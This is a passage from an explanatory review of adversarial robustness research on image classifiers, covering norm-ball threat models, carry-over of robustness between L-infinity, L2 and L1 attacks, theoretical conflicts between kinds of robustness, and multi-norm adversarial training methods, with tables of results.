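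The patch attack was fairly weak because it used a single patch, designed on 27 photographs and placed at random. But the rectangle-trained networks also stayed accurate when the attack was tailored to each image. On 40 photographs of stop signs with simulated stickers, an ordinary network kept 25% accuracy after 1,000 attack steps, the best L-infinity-trained network kept 42.5%, and the best rectangle-trained network kept 90.5%.

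More robustness carried over between the two types of attack on the traffic signs, which are 32 by 32 pixels like CIFAR-10 images. Training on rectangles raised accuracy against L-infinity attacks at 8/255 from 24.65% to between 39% and 47%, depending on the version. Training on L-infinity attacks raised accuracy against patches covering 10% of the image from 58.62% to 70.21%.

Robustness in the ball is necessary against attackers who can edit individual pixel values, including anyone who submits a digital file, as long as changes within the ball don't alter the correct label. It is not necessary for robustness in general. Attackers who work with physical objects usually have less choice about where they make changes but can make larger ones.

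### An unsolved problem with clear rules

Goodfellow calls the norm ball the "drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. The problem is easy to state and has proved very hard to solve, but he does not present it as a model of real attacks and considers it irrelevant for most practical purposes.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a precise threat model also makes claims about defences falsifiable. "This network resists small changes" is hard to refute, but enough adversarial examples would refute "this network classifies 60% of the test images correctly under any L-infinity perturbation of up to 8/255". They add that an attacker is good at finding rare failures, because it searches for them deliberately. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching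 the failure. These are good reasons to test the worst case within an exact threat model, but they apply equally well to a set of rotations or a union of several norm balls.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the case for clean problems by describing what happened when researchers moved on to messier ones. They compare image classifiers with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose safeguards attackers try to get round with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. With images, they argue, researchers knew what counted as a success (a wrong label), what the attacker could do (for example, change pixels by at most 8/255) and how to search for strong attacks (follow the gradient). Jailbreak researchers have none of these:

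- Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and attackers may be able to fool the judge as well.
- An image attacker must leave the true class unchanged, since swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack. A chatbot should never produce certain answers whatever the prompt, so there is no starting point from which to measure a distance.
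- Text comes in discrete units, which makes gradients much less useful, and people still find better attacks than automated methods do.
- Companies change their models without announcing it, so other researchers often cannot repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues conclude that if researchers cannot make progress on narrow, formal problems, they have little hope of making progress on broader ones. They count robustness within norm balls among the problems still largely unsolved after a decade. They also discuss the opposing view that the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones.

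The comparison supports having clear rules, but it doesn't establish that researchers learn anything general from these particular ones. A problem can stay unsolved for ten years because it contains the core difficulty of a whole field or because of a difficulty specific to that problem. In his talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) contrasted the field's record with that of symmetric-key cryptography, which took less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he calls "basically perfect". After a similar time, researchers on adversarial examples were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He saw progress mostly in knowing how to test properly. On practical attacks, he asked in his slides, "Who even is the adversary here?", and he called for more attacks and defences on systems that people use.

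Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, object to the fixed budget. They concede that L-infinity allows convenient comparisons based on a single number, but argue that such comparisons reward "overfitting a particular threat model". They illustrate this with a simple linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Earlier researchers had measured its error rate at 99% under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25. Galloway and colleagues cut the error to 59% by penalising large weights during training, and to 25% with an extreme penalty. They regard any one of these figures as uninformative without the error rates at other budgets.

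One proposed alternative to a fixed norm ball is to plot robustness curves under several norms, raising the budget until accuracy falls below chance. This would make it harder to tune a defence to one norm and budget, but it would not give the single ranking that makes a leaderboard easy to read.

### What attackers actually need

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the security claims in the literature on defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty papers that used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may add a perturbation up to a fixed norm. Many of these papers described such perturbations as a security threat. To check this claim, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what each may submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

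| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given image with changes that no person can detect | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given image with any change that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks like a real input | passing a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards watch |
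| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content | spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The norm ball does not match any of these. It is closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case of an attacker who needs one. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped, and spammers make their own images from scratch rather than altering a randomly chosen one.

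The examples in the papers were also unconvincing. A common one was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier, works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning, and wind already blows signs over. To hide a number plate from a camera, an attacker could use a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, so that a person reviewing it cannot read the plate either.

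Gilmer and colleagues also propose the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unmodified images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD misclassifies 12.7% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 4.8% for the same network with standard training. An attacker submitting random test images would need about 8 tries on average to find a mistake in the PGD-trained network and about 21 in the standard one.

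Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with this part. He argues that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The choice between a defended and an undefended model should depend on how often attacks are likely to occur. For one ImageNet defence, he calculated that it improved overall accuracy only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. The same calculation gives 15.7% for the wide network of 2017, using its accuracy under 20-step PGD. It gives just under 5% for the record-holder of 2025 compared with the best ordinary classifier, assuming that classifier would get every attacked image wrong. All these percentages assume that attackers stay within the ball, and a stronger attack could raise them.

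Gilmer and colleagues tested a norm-ball defence under a more realistic constraint. They used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken at its L-infinity budget of 0.3. They let an attacker change any pixel by any amount, except those within two steps of the digit's strokes. The digits remained perfectly readable, but the network's accuracy was 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the network's weights or training data. Half of the time, this caused an error within six tries.

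This result is strong evidence that the network had not learned to recognise digits as people do. It is weaker evidence about CIFAR-10, because the network relied on thresholding pixel values, which does not work on colour photographs.

Gilmer and colleagues also complained that researchers kept publishing defences whose reported robustness later turned out not to exist, and they counted 18 of them. For a more reliable measure, they suggested leaving some kinds of content-preserving change out of training and then testing the model on those. AutoAttack has since made inflated scores easier to detect, which weakens the complaint somewhat, but a more accurate score at 8/255 still measures robustness only to changes within the ball.

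They still accept the norm ball as basic research, provided that papers stop presenting it as security. Rando and colleagues similarly ask researchers to say whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to understand the science. That settles much of the argument about motives, but researchers still disagree on the empirical question of whether solutions to the toy problem are useful for anything else.

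### Predictions about carry-over

Goodfellow had expected something simple, perhaps a Bayesian network (one that keeps track of its own uncertainty), to do well both on the images that label propagation can score and on those it cannot. In the 2018 lecture he called the outcome disappointing. The best results came from training directly on the quantity that the test measures, and the resulting defences "do not generalize out of the norm ball". His evidence included early L1 attacks on the MNIST network. He noted that certified defences have the same limitation, because each proof covers only one norm ball.

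If his original hope was right, networks with higher robust accuracy at 8/255 should also do better under other norms, at larger budgets and against changes such as rotation or blur, whatever method produced the higher score. Under his later verdict, adversarially trained networks should gain little robustness outside the ball they trained on. He thought indirect methods, such as label smoothing, were the most likely to generalise. Label smoothing trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct answer.

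Carlini and colleagues make a much weaker claim, that robustness within the ball is a minimum requirement. This claim does not depend on how far gains at 8/255 carry over to perturbations outside the ball, so evidence that they do not carry over would not refute it. Such evidence would, however, remove most of the practical reason for pursuing a higher score.

Gilmer and colleagues see no clear relationship between robustness within the norm ball and security when the attacker's capabilities are unknown. On their view, a network's rank at 8/255 should be a poor predictor of its rank under changes it was not trained on, and a defence that lowers accuracy on clean images may reduce security. Borji goes further and suspects that the problem may have no solution with current architectures. If so, even much larger networks and far more training images would not make a classifier robust to the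 range of changes that people handle easily.

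## What geometry and theorems say about robustness outside the ball

A network that classifies an image correctly throughout the 8/255 ball also classifies it correctly throughout any other set of perturbations that the ball contains. Robustness to perturbations outside the ball depends on the particular network.

### What fits inside the ball

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the 8/255 ball is a cube in 3,072 dimensions. Its corners are at an L2 distance of 1.74 and an L1 distance of 96.4 from its centre, but its faces are only about 0.031 away in both norms. An attacker can leave the cube by changing a single value by slightly more than 8/255. The largest L2 and L1 balls that fit inside the cube therefore each have a radius of about 0.031. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is 16 times that radius, and the usual L1 budget of 12 is about 380 times.

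The table gives the largest budget in each norm that robustness at a usual budget guarantees.

| Robust at | Guaranteed L-infinity | Guaranteed L2 | Guaranteed L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.009 (2.3/255) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 0.004 (1/255) | 0.217 | 12 |

Enlarging the cube to contain the L2 ball of radius 0.5 would not solve the problem. The L-infinity budget would have to be 0.5, which would let an attacker turn every image the same solid grey.

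Theorems that convert between norms in this way have a similar limitation. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends its L2 results to L-infinity with the inequality ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d ‖x‖∞, where d is the number of values in x. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an L2 theorem must hold at a budget of 1.74 to cover L-infinity attacks at 8/255.

Whether an L2 or L1 attack stays inside the cube depends on how concentrated it is. An L2 attack with a budget of 0.5 stays inside if it spreads that budget evenly over at least 255 values, and an L1 attack with a budget of 12 stays inside if it spreads that budget evenly over at least 383. But L1 attackers have a reason to concentrate their changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that the steepest step under L1 changes only the value with the largest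 gradient.

For a linear classifier, it is possible to work out exactly how much the norms can differ. Let m be the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a rival, and let w be the list of weights that determines how the gap changes with each pixel value. If pixel limits don't get in the way, the classifier withstands budgets up to

- m/‖w‖₁ in L-infinity,
- m/‖w‖₂ in L2,
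- m/‖w‖∞ in L1.

Suppose a linear classifier with weight vector w keeps its prediction on a CIFAR-10 image under any perturbation with L-infinity norm below 8/255, but no larger limit. If w has a single non-zero entry, the corresponding L2 and L1 limits are also 8/255, or about 0.031. If all entries of w have the same size, the L2 limit is 1.74 and the L1 limit is 96.4. So a classifier that is robust at L-infinity 8/255 can have almost no robustness to the usual L2 and L1 attacks, or far more than the usual tests require.

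*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity attacks at 8/255. The network had 48.1% robust accuracy under those attacks, 59.7% under L2 attacks at 0.5 and 6.3% under L1 attacks at 12. The geometry did not guarantee that accuracy would be high under the L2 attacks or low under the L1 attacks.

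*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) suggests a possible reason for the carry-over to L2. An operator norm measures how much a layer can amplify a perturbation. In an experiment on random matrices with the overall size of the weights held fixed, raising either the L-infinity or the L2 operator norm raised the other as well. The experiment did not use matrices from trained networks, but if trained layers behave the same way, a layer fragile under one norm will tend to be fragile under the other.

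### Robustness in two norms at once

Robustness in two norms can imply robustness in others. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1*, derived the minimum robustness a classifier has in the norms between L1 and L-infinity, given its robustness in those two.

Without any assumption about the classifier, adding L-infinity robustness to L1 robustness barely increases the guaranteed L2 robustness. The smallest perturbation in L2 norm that lies outside both the L1 and L-infinity balls changes one value by 8/255 and each of the others by about 0.0039. Its L2 norm is 0.218, compared with the 0.217 that L1 robustness alone guarantees.

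The result is much stronger if the classifier is affine, meaning that each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Such a classifier separates any two classes with a flat boundary. If both balls lie on the correct side, so does every line segment from a point in one to a point in the other. Together, these segments form the convex hull of the two balls.

Croce and Hein proved that, measured in the Lp norm, the smallest perturbation outside the hull has the size

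$$r_p = \epsilon_1\,(k+\alpha^q)^{-1/q}$$

where ε₁ and ε∞ are the two budgets, k and α are the whole and fractional parts of ε₁/ε∞, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the usual budgets and the L2 norm:

1. ε₁/ε∞ is 12 divided by 8/255, or 382.5, so k is 382 and α is 0.5.
2. For p = 2, q is also 2, and the bracket is 382 + 0.25 = 382.25.
3. The radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614.

An affine classifier that withstands L1 attacks at 12 and L-infinity attacks at 8/255 also withstands L2 attacks up to a radius of 0.6138, above the usual budget of 0.5, whether or not it was trained on L2 attacks. (The 2022 paper prints the radius as 0.6178, but its formula gives 0.6138.)

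The margins of the linear classifier give almost the same number. Robustness in L∞ and L1 means that m is at least ε∞‖w‖₁ and at least ε₁‖w‖∞. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ × ‖w‖∞, the L2 radius m/‖w‖₂ must be at least √(ε₁ε∞), which is 0.6136. This bound does not depend on the number of pixels, so it does not weaken for larger images, unlike the guarantee without the affine assumption.

The theorem also covers norms that researchers rarely test. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, complain that attacks use p = 1, 2 or infinity by default, and find that values from 1.3 to 1.5 give the best balance between sparse and smooth perturbations. For p = 1.5, the formula gives a radius of 1.65. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) uses convex hulls to study attacks on a few pixels.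 The hull of those attacks is the part of a stretched L1 ball within the permitted range of pixel values.

Neural networks are not affine, so their decision boundaries can have dents. A network could withstand every L1 perturbation and every L-infinity perturbation within the budgets but fail on mixtures of the two, including some that are small in L2. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These networks divide the input space into a huge number of regions and are affine within each, usually with a different formula. Croce and Hein's guarantee for these networks extends only to the nearest region border or class boundary.

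To obtain useful guarantees, they trained networks with a penalty that pushes both kinds of border away from the training images. On CIFAR-10, they used budgets of 2/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L1 and 0.1 in L2, and could certify 35.4% of the first 1,000 test images against all three norms. Clean accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. They could not certify any answers from an L-infinity-trained network, although it kept 47.5% accuracy under the attacks.

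In 2022, Croce and Hein conjectured that the hull formula also holds approximately for ordinary networks. They tested this by fine-tuning an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 with several pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets, from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. The hull formula gives the same L2 radius for every pair, about 0.61. Without the affine assumption, the guaranteed radius would vary from about 0.1 to 0.4. The fine-tuned networks had similar L2 robustness curves, as the formula predicts, but some of the similarity may come from their shared starting network, which already had 59.8% accuracy under L2 attacks at 0.5.

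We can conclude little from the theorem about networks trained only at 8/255, because it requires robustness to L1 attacks of radius 12, and the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 had almost none.

### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a single classifier cannot always be robust to two kinds of perturbation, even when separate classifiers can be robust to each. Their proof uses a simple artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues had designed to study the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

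Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with high probability, say 97.7%, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is random, with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant. With d = 3,072 and α = 2, η is only 0.036, so a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y. But the sum of all the weak features has mean 111y and standard deviation 55, so its sign matches y 97.7% of the time.

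So there are two good ways to classify these inputs, with opposite weaknesses:

- **Use the strong feature.** An L-infinity attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change its sign. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can spend it all on this feature and flip it.
- **Add up the weak features.** An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the sum by at most 2. An L-infinity attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.072, moves the sum by 222 and turns an average of +111 into −111.

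Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can be robust to both L-infinity attacks at 2η and L1 attacks at 2, and they call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks average at most 50%, which always answering +1 would also achieve.

The proof shows that the two attackers can produce identical inputs from opposite classes. Starting from an input labelled +1, the L-infinity attacker lowers every weak feature by 2η, so the strong feature still looks like +1 but the weak ones now look like −1. Starting from an input labelled −1, the L1 attacker flips the strong feature, which produces the same pattern. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so any label it predicts is right for one and wrong for the other. The same argument works with the labels swapped, so the classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 100%.

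A similar theorem covers rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid, made the strong one slightly noisy and let the attacker move it to any of N positions. With N = 49, which corresponds to shifts of up to three pixels, one classifier can keep its error under 10% against L-infinity attacks and another can do so against the shifts, but any single classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least about 42.5%.

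The same task shows that the convex-hull result can fail for non-linear classifiers. With somewhat different budgets, a non-linear classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who can choose either norm for each input. But an attacker who combines two-thirds of the L-infinity budget with one-third of the L1 budget can set the strong feature to zero and cancel the mean of every weak feature. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

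*TaFD* (2026) proves that resisting norm-bounded attacks can conflict with resisting colour changes. The theorem approximates the extra loss from a very small perturbation by the size of the loss gradient. Resisting colour changes requires a gradient with no component in the directions that change colour. Resisting norm-bounded attacks requires the smallest achievable gradient, which under the theorem's assumptions still has a component in those directions. Training against both therefore involves a compromise, but the theorem does not establish how much accuracy is lost at realistic budgets.

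Tramèr and Boneh found a much milder conflict on real images than in their artificial task. They trained Mądry and colleagues' wide network design on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or 7.84. They trained the combined network on whichever attack raised the loss more on each image. The figures are percentages of 1,000 test images classified correctly, and the last column is union accuracy.

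| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If L1 and L-infinity robustness did not conflict, a single network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, the lower of the two specialist networks' scores. The combined network fell 5.1 points short. The L1-trained network did fairly well under L-infinity attacks, but the L-infinity-trained network did badly under L1 attacks.

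The L-infinity-trained network had 8.7% accuracy when an attacker could choose either L-infinity noise or a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. A network trained on both attacks had 65.7%, which fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker L-infinity noise with a smaller rotation and shift. For the network trained on L1 and L-infinity noise, mixing the two lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits the geometry, since the convex hull of the norm balls covers mixtures of norm-bounded noise but not rotations.

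Results on the MNIST handwritten digits were worse. Specialists reached 91.1% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, 78.5% under L1 and 71.8% under L2, but the best combined network had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. The L-infinity specialist had 78.1% accuracy under L2 attacks with PGD, but 11.3% once Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that do not need gradients. Like the 2017 network, it relied on thresholding pixel values, which hides the gradient from PGD, so the good L2 result of 2017 may well not have reflected real robustness.

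### How far apart the classes are

The conflict in the artificial task is unavoidable because attackers can make the classes indistinguishable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured whether real image classes are close enough for attackers to do this within the usual L-infinity budgets.

In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 (54/255) apart in L-infinity distance. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220 (56/255). Perturbing two images by up to 8/255 each can bring them at most 16/255 closer together. The balls around the closest two training images would not touch until the budget reached about 27/255.

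Yang and colleagues proved that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is robust to perturbations of size r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by at most r, the altered picture is still within r of a cat and at least 2r − r = r from every other class, so cat is still the nearest class, except for a possible tie at exactly r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is not inherent in image classification.

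The theorem requires the separation to hold for every image that could occur, not only for the 60,000 in the data set, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cannot establish this. A gap between sampled images is weak evidence because L-infinity distance depends only on the value that differs most. If someone drew 60,000 inputs from Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task with 3,072 weak features, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is over 40 times the L-infinity budget of 0.072. The sample would look very well separated, although no classifier for that task can be robust to both attacks.

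The distances were also measured only in L-infinity. An L-infinity distance of 0.212 guarantees only that the L2 distance is at least 0.212, and the theorem would need 1.0 to cover the usual L2 budget. The actual L2 distances may well be large enough, but the L-infinity measurements do not establish this.

A fixed ball can also be the wrong shape. If a small change in one direction turns a cat into a dog, but a large change in another direction leaves it a cat, no single radius suits both directions. Requiring the same answer throughout the ball can then make a classifier less accurate. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a measure of size that depends on direction, so that a change towards another class counts as large. Under this measure, the true labelling is always robust at a threshold of 1. Computing the measure exactly requires knowing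 the true class boundaries, so testers would have to approximate it.

### Existing is not the same as being found

Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues showed that a standard network can represent a classifier that is robust on the CIFAR-10 test images. They trained a wide residual network on those same images, and it had 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031, though it may simply have memorised the images.

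When they trained the same design on the training images only, standard adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of about 93% on those images but 43.5% on the test set. The best setting of TRADES reached 48.6% on the test set. Both methods made the networks' outputs change much more gradually around each image, as the theorem requires, but the robustness did not fully extend to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the best result to 52.3% but did not help standard adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern with two norms. Their combined networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, so at least part of the conflict they measured may come from poor generalisation.

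A shortage of data may limit robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a task in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples. On CIFAR-10, it identifies training set size as the main factor in robust accuracy. The gains that later record-holders made with millions of synthetic images fit this explanation.

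Computational limits could also make robustness hard to achieve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem about tasks where robust classifiers exist and are learnable in principle, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find them. Such algorithms learn from averages over the data instead of individual examples, much as gradient-based training does. Nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 is such a task.

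The network may also be too small. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit a set of labelled points and give the right label throughout a ball around each one. This number depends on the ratio of the budget to half the distance between the closest points from different classes. The ratio is about 0.30 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the distance Yang and colleagues measured.

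When the ratio is extremely small, robustness needs no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors, but it needs more as the ratio grows. For L2 balls, over most of the range, the number of parameters known to be enough grows with the fourth power of the ratio, so doubling the budget multiplies it by 16. For L-infinity balls with a ratio above one half, Kim and colleagues constructed data sets that a network can fit robustly only if its first layer has at least as many units as the input has values, provided there are more data points than values. On CIFAR-10 that would be 3,072 units, and the ratio passes one half at a budget of about 13.5/255. These are worst cases, and smaller networks may be enough for real photographs. The theorems guarantee only that a large enough network can fit its training images robustly, which adversarially trained networks already do fairly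 well at 8/255.

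## Training experiments with other norms and larger budgets

Geometry alone does not determine how well a network trained at 8/255 resists attacks in other norms or at larger budgets, so researchers have trained networks of the same design on different threat models and attacked each network under all of them. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, but one of the earliest used handwritten digits.

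### An L1-based attack on the MNIST network

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L_1-Based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Their method, the elastic-net attack or EAD, has no L-infinity limit. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

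where f is low when the network prefers a wrong class by a chosen lead κ, and c and β are weights. The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

Sharma and Chen generated the altered digits using three ordinary networks of the same design, then tested them on the defended network. They never used the defended network's gradients, so gradient masking could not have protected it. The table gives the results on 1,000 test digits, counting any wrong answer as a successful attack.

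| Attack | Success (%) | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9 | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5 | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6 | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9 | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

EAD with κ = 30 succeeded almost as often as PGD while making about an eighth of the total change. Sharma and Chen considered the visual distortion minimal, but the untargeted examples they printed came from the κ = 10 setting, which succeeded only 40% of the time. At κ = 30 the mean L1 change was 34.3, well above the 19.9 between the closest 7 and 9 in Goodfellow's table, so some of the successful images may no longer have shown the original digit.

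The network had little protection against concentrated changes, as one would expect from a network that works by thresholding pixel values. The experiment therefore needed to be repeated on colour photographs.

### Training on one norm, testing on three

Besides the L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 described earlier, Croce and Hein trained the same architecture separately on L2 and L1 attacks. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

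| Trained on | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

Robustness to L-infinity or L1 attacks carried over well to L2. It carried over poorly from L1 to L-infinity, and even worse from L-infinity to L1. The network that would rank first of the three at 8/255 has by far the lowest union accuracy.

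They also trained a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, on L-infinity attacks. It scored 52.0% at 8/255, 3.9 points more than the ResNet-18. Its L2 accuracy was the same as the ResNet-18's, at 59.7%, and its L1 accuracy was only 2.8 points higher, at 9.1%. They used a TRADES-style loss for the larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of network size.

Networks that they trained further on a different norm give a cleaner comparison. They took a WideResNet-70-16, a very large network that Gowal and colleagues had trained on L2 attacks, and trained it for three more epochs (passes through the training images) on L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.1% to 58.5%, while its L2 accuracy fell from 81.7% to 73.5% and its L1 accuracy from 34.6% to 11.4%. A network can therefore gain about 15 points on the standard test while losing robustness under both other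 norms.

### Training on several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to train on all three norms. MAX, the method described earlier, trains on whichever attack raises the loss most. AVG trains on all three attacks, and SAT picks one norm at random for each batch of images.

Maini and colleagues objected that in MAX and AVG each attack searches only its own ball and makes no use of the other two. Their alternative, multi steepest descent or MSD, combines the norms inside a single attack. At each step it does the following:

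1. It calculates the gradient of the loss once.
2. It proposes three moves. The L-infinity move changes every value by the same amount, the L2 move follows the gradient itself, and the L1 move changes only the values with the largest gradients.
3. It pulls each of the three results back inside the ball for its own norm.
4. It runs all three through the network and keeps the one with the highest loss as the starting point for the next step.

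An attack can therefore begin with an L-infinity step and continue with an L1 step. The result always lies in one of the three balls, because every step ends with a projection into one of them.

A ResNet-18 trained with MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. Its accuracy under L-infinity attacks was 48.0%, only 2.7 points below that of a network trained on that norm alone. MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the MSD settings tested gave a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of the MAX settings gave one above 40%.

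Part of this advantage came from weak testing. When Croce and Hein attacked the same CIFAR-10 network with the main components of AutoAttack, its union accuracy was 41.4%. Its L-infinity accuracy fell from 48.0% to 43.1%, partly because they used a slightly larger budget, 8/255 instead of 0.03. But its L1 accuracy also fell, from 53.0% to 46.5%, although the L1 budget was still 12. Their own networks trained with MAX and MSD had almost identical union accuracies, 44.0% and 43.9%.

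#### How E-AT picks a norm

Croce and Hein's own method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), leaves out L2 because the convex-hull result suggests that training on L1 and L-infinity is enough. They also found that the L2 attack almost never had the highest loss of the three during MAX training. The L-infinity attack had the highest loss three to four times as often as the L1 attack.

For each batch of images, E-AT uses either an L1 or an L-infinity attack, and chooses between them as follows:

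1. It keeps a running average of the network's error rate under each of the two attacks and resets both averages at the start of every epoch.
2. It draws a norm at random. The probability of drawing L1 is the L1 error rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, and likewise for L-infinity.
3. It attacks the batch in that norm and trains the network on the result.
4. It adds the error rate on that batch to the running average for that norm. This needs no extra attacks.

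Suppose a network gets 52% of images wrong under L-infinity attacks and 92% wrong under L1 attacks, roughly the test errors of an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18. E-AT would then use L1 attacks with probability 92/(52 + 92), or 64%. As the L1 error falls, E-AT uses L-infinity attacks more often.

The adaptive rule matters less than the choice of norms. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18, they got a union accuracy of 42.2% whether they used the adaptive rule or drew the two norms with equal probability. When they trained a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch, the adaptive rule gave 46.4%, compared with 45.1% for equal probability.

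Only three epochs of fine-tuning raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 7.7% to 48.7% under L1 attacks and from 59.8% to 68.1% under L2 attacks, although it was not trained on L2 attacks. Its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. The same three epochs on an ordinary, undefended network gave a union accuracy of 29.8% and reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6%. L-infinity training evidently helped the network gain L1 robustness during fine-tuning, even though it gave almost none by itself.

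#### Later methods

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, try to stop a network from losing L-infinity robustness while it learns to resist L1 attacks. They attack each image in both norms. If the network still classifies the image correctly under the L-infinity attack, they penalize any difference between its outputs on the two attacked versions. In each epoch, they also train a copy of the network on unmodified images and keep the parts of its weight changes that point in the same direction as those from adversarial training.

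The table compares the methods on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch at the usual three budgets. The "Cost" column shows how many percentage points each method loses at 8/255 relative to the network trained on L-infinity alone, which scored 48.1%. Training that network took 151 seconds per epoch.

| Method | Clean | 8/255 | Cost | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
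| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 7.4 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 7.3 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 2.4 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
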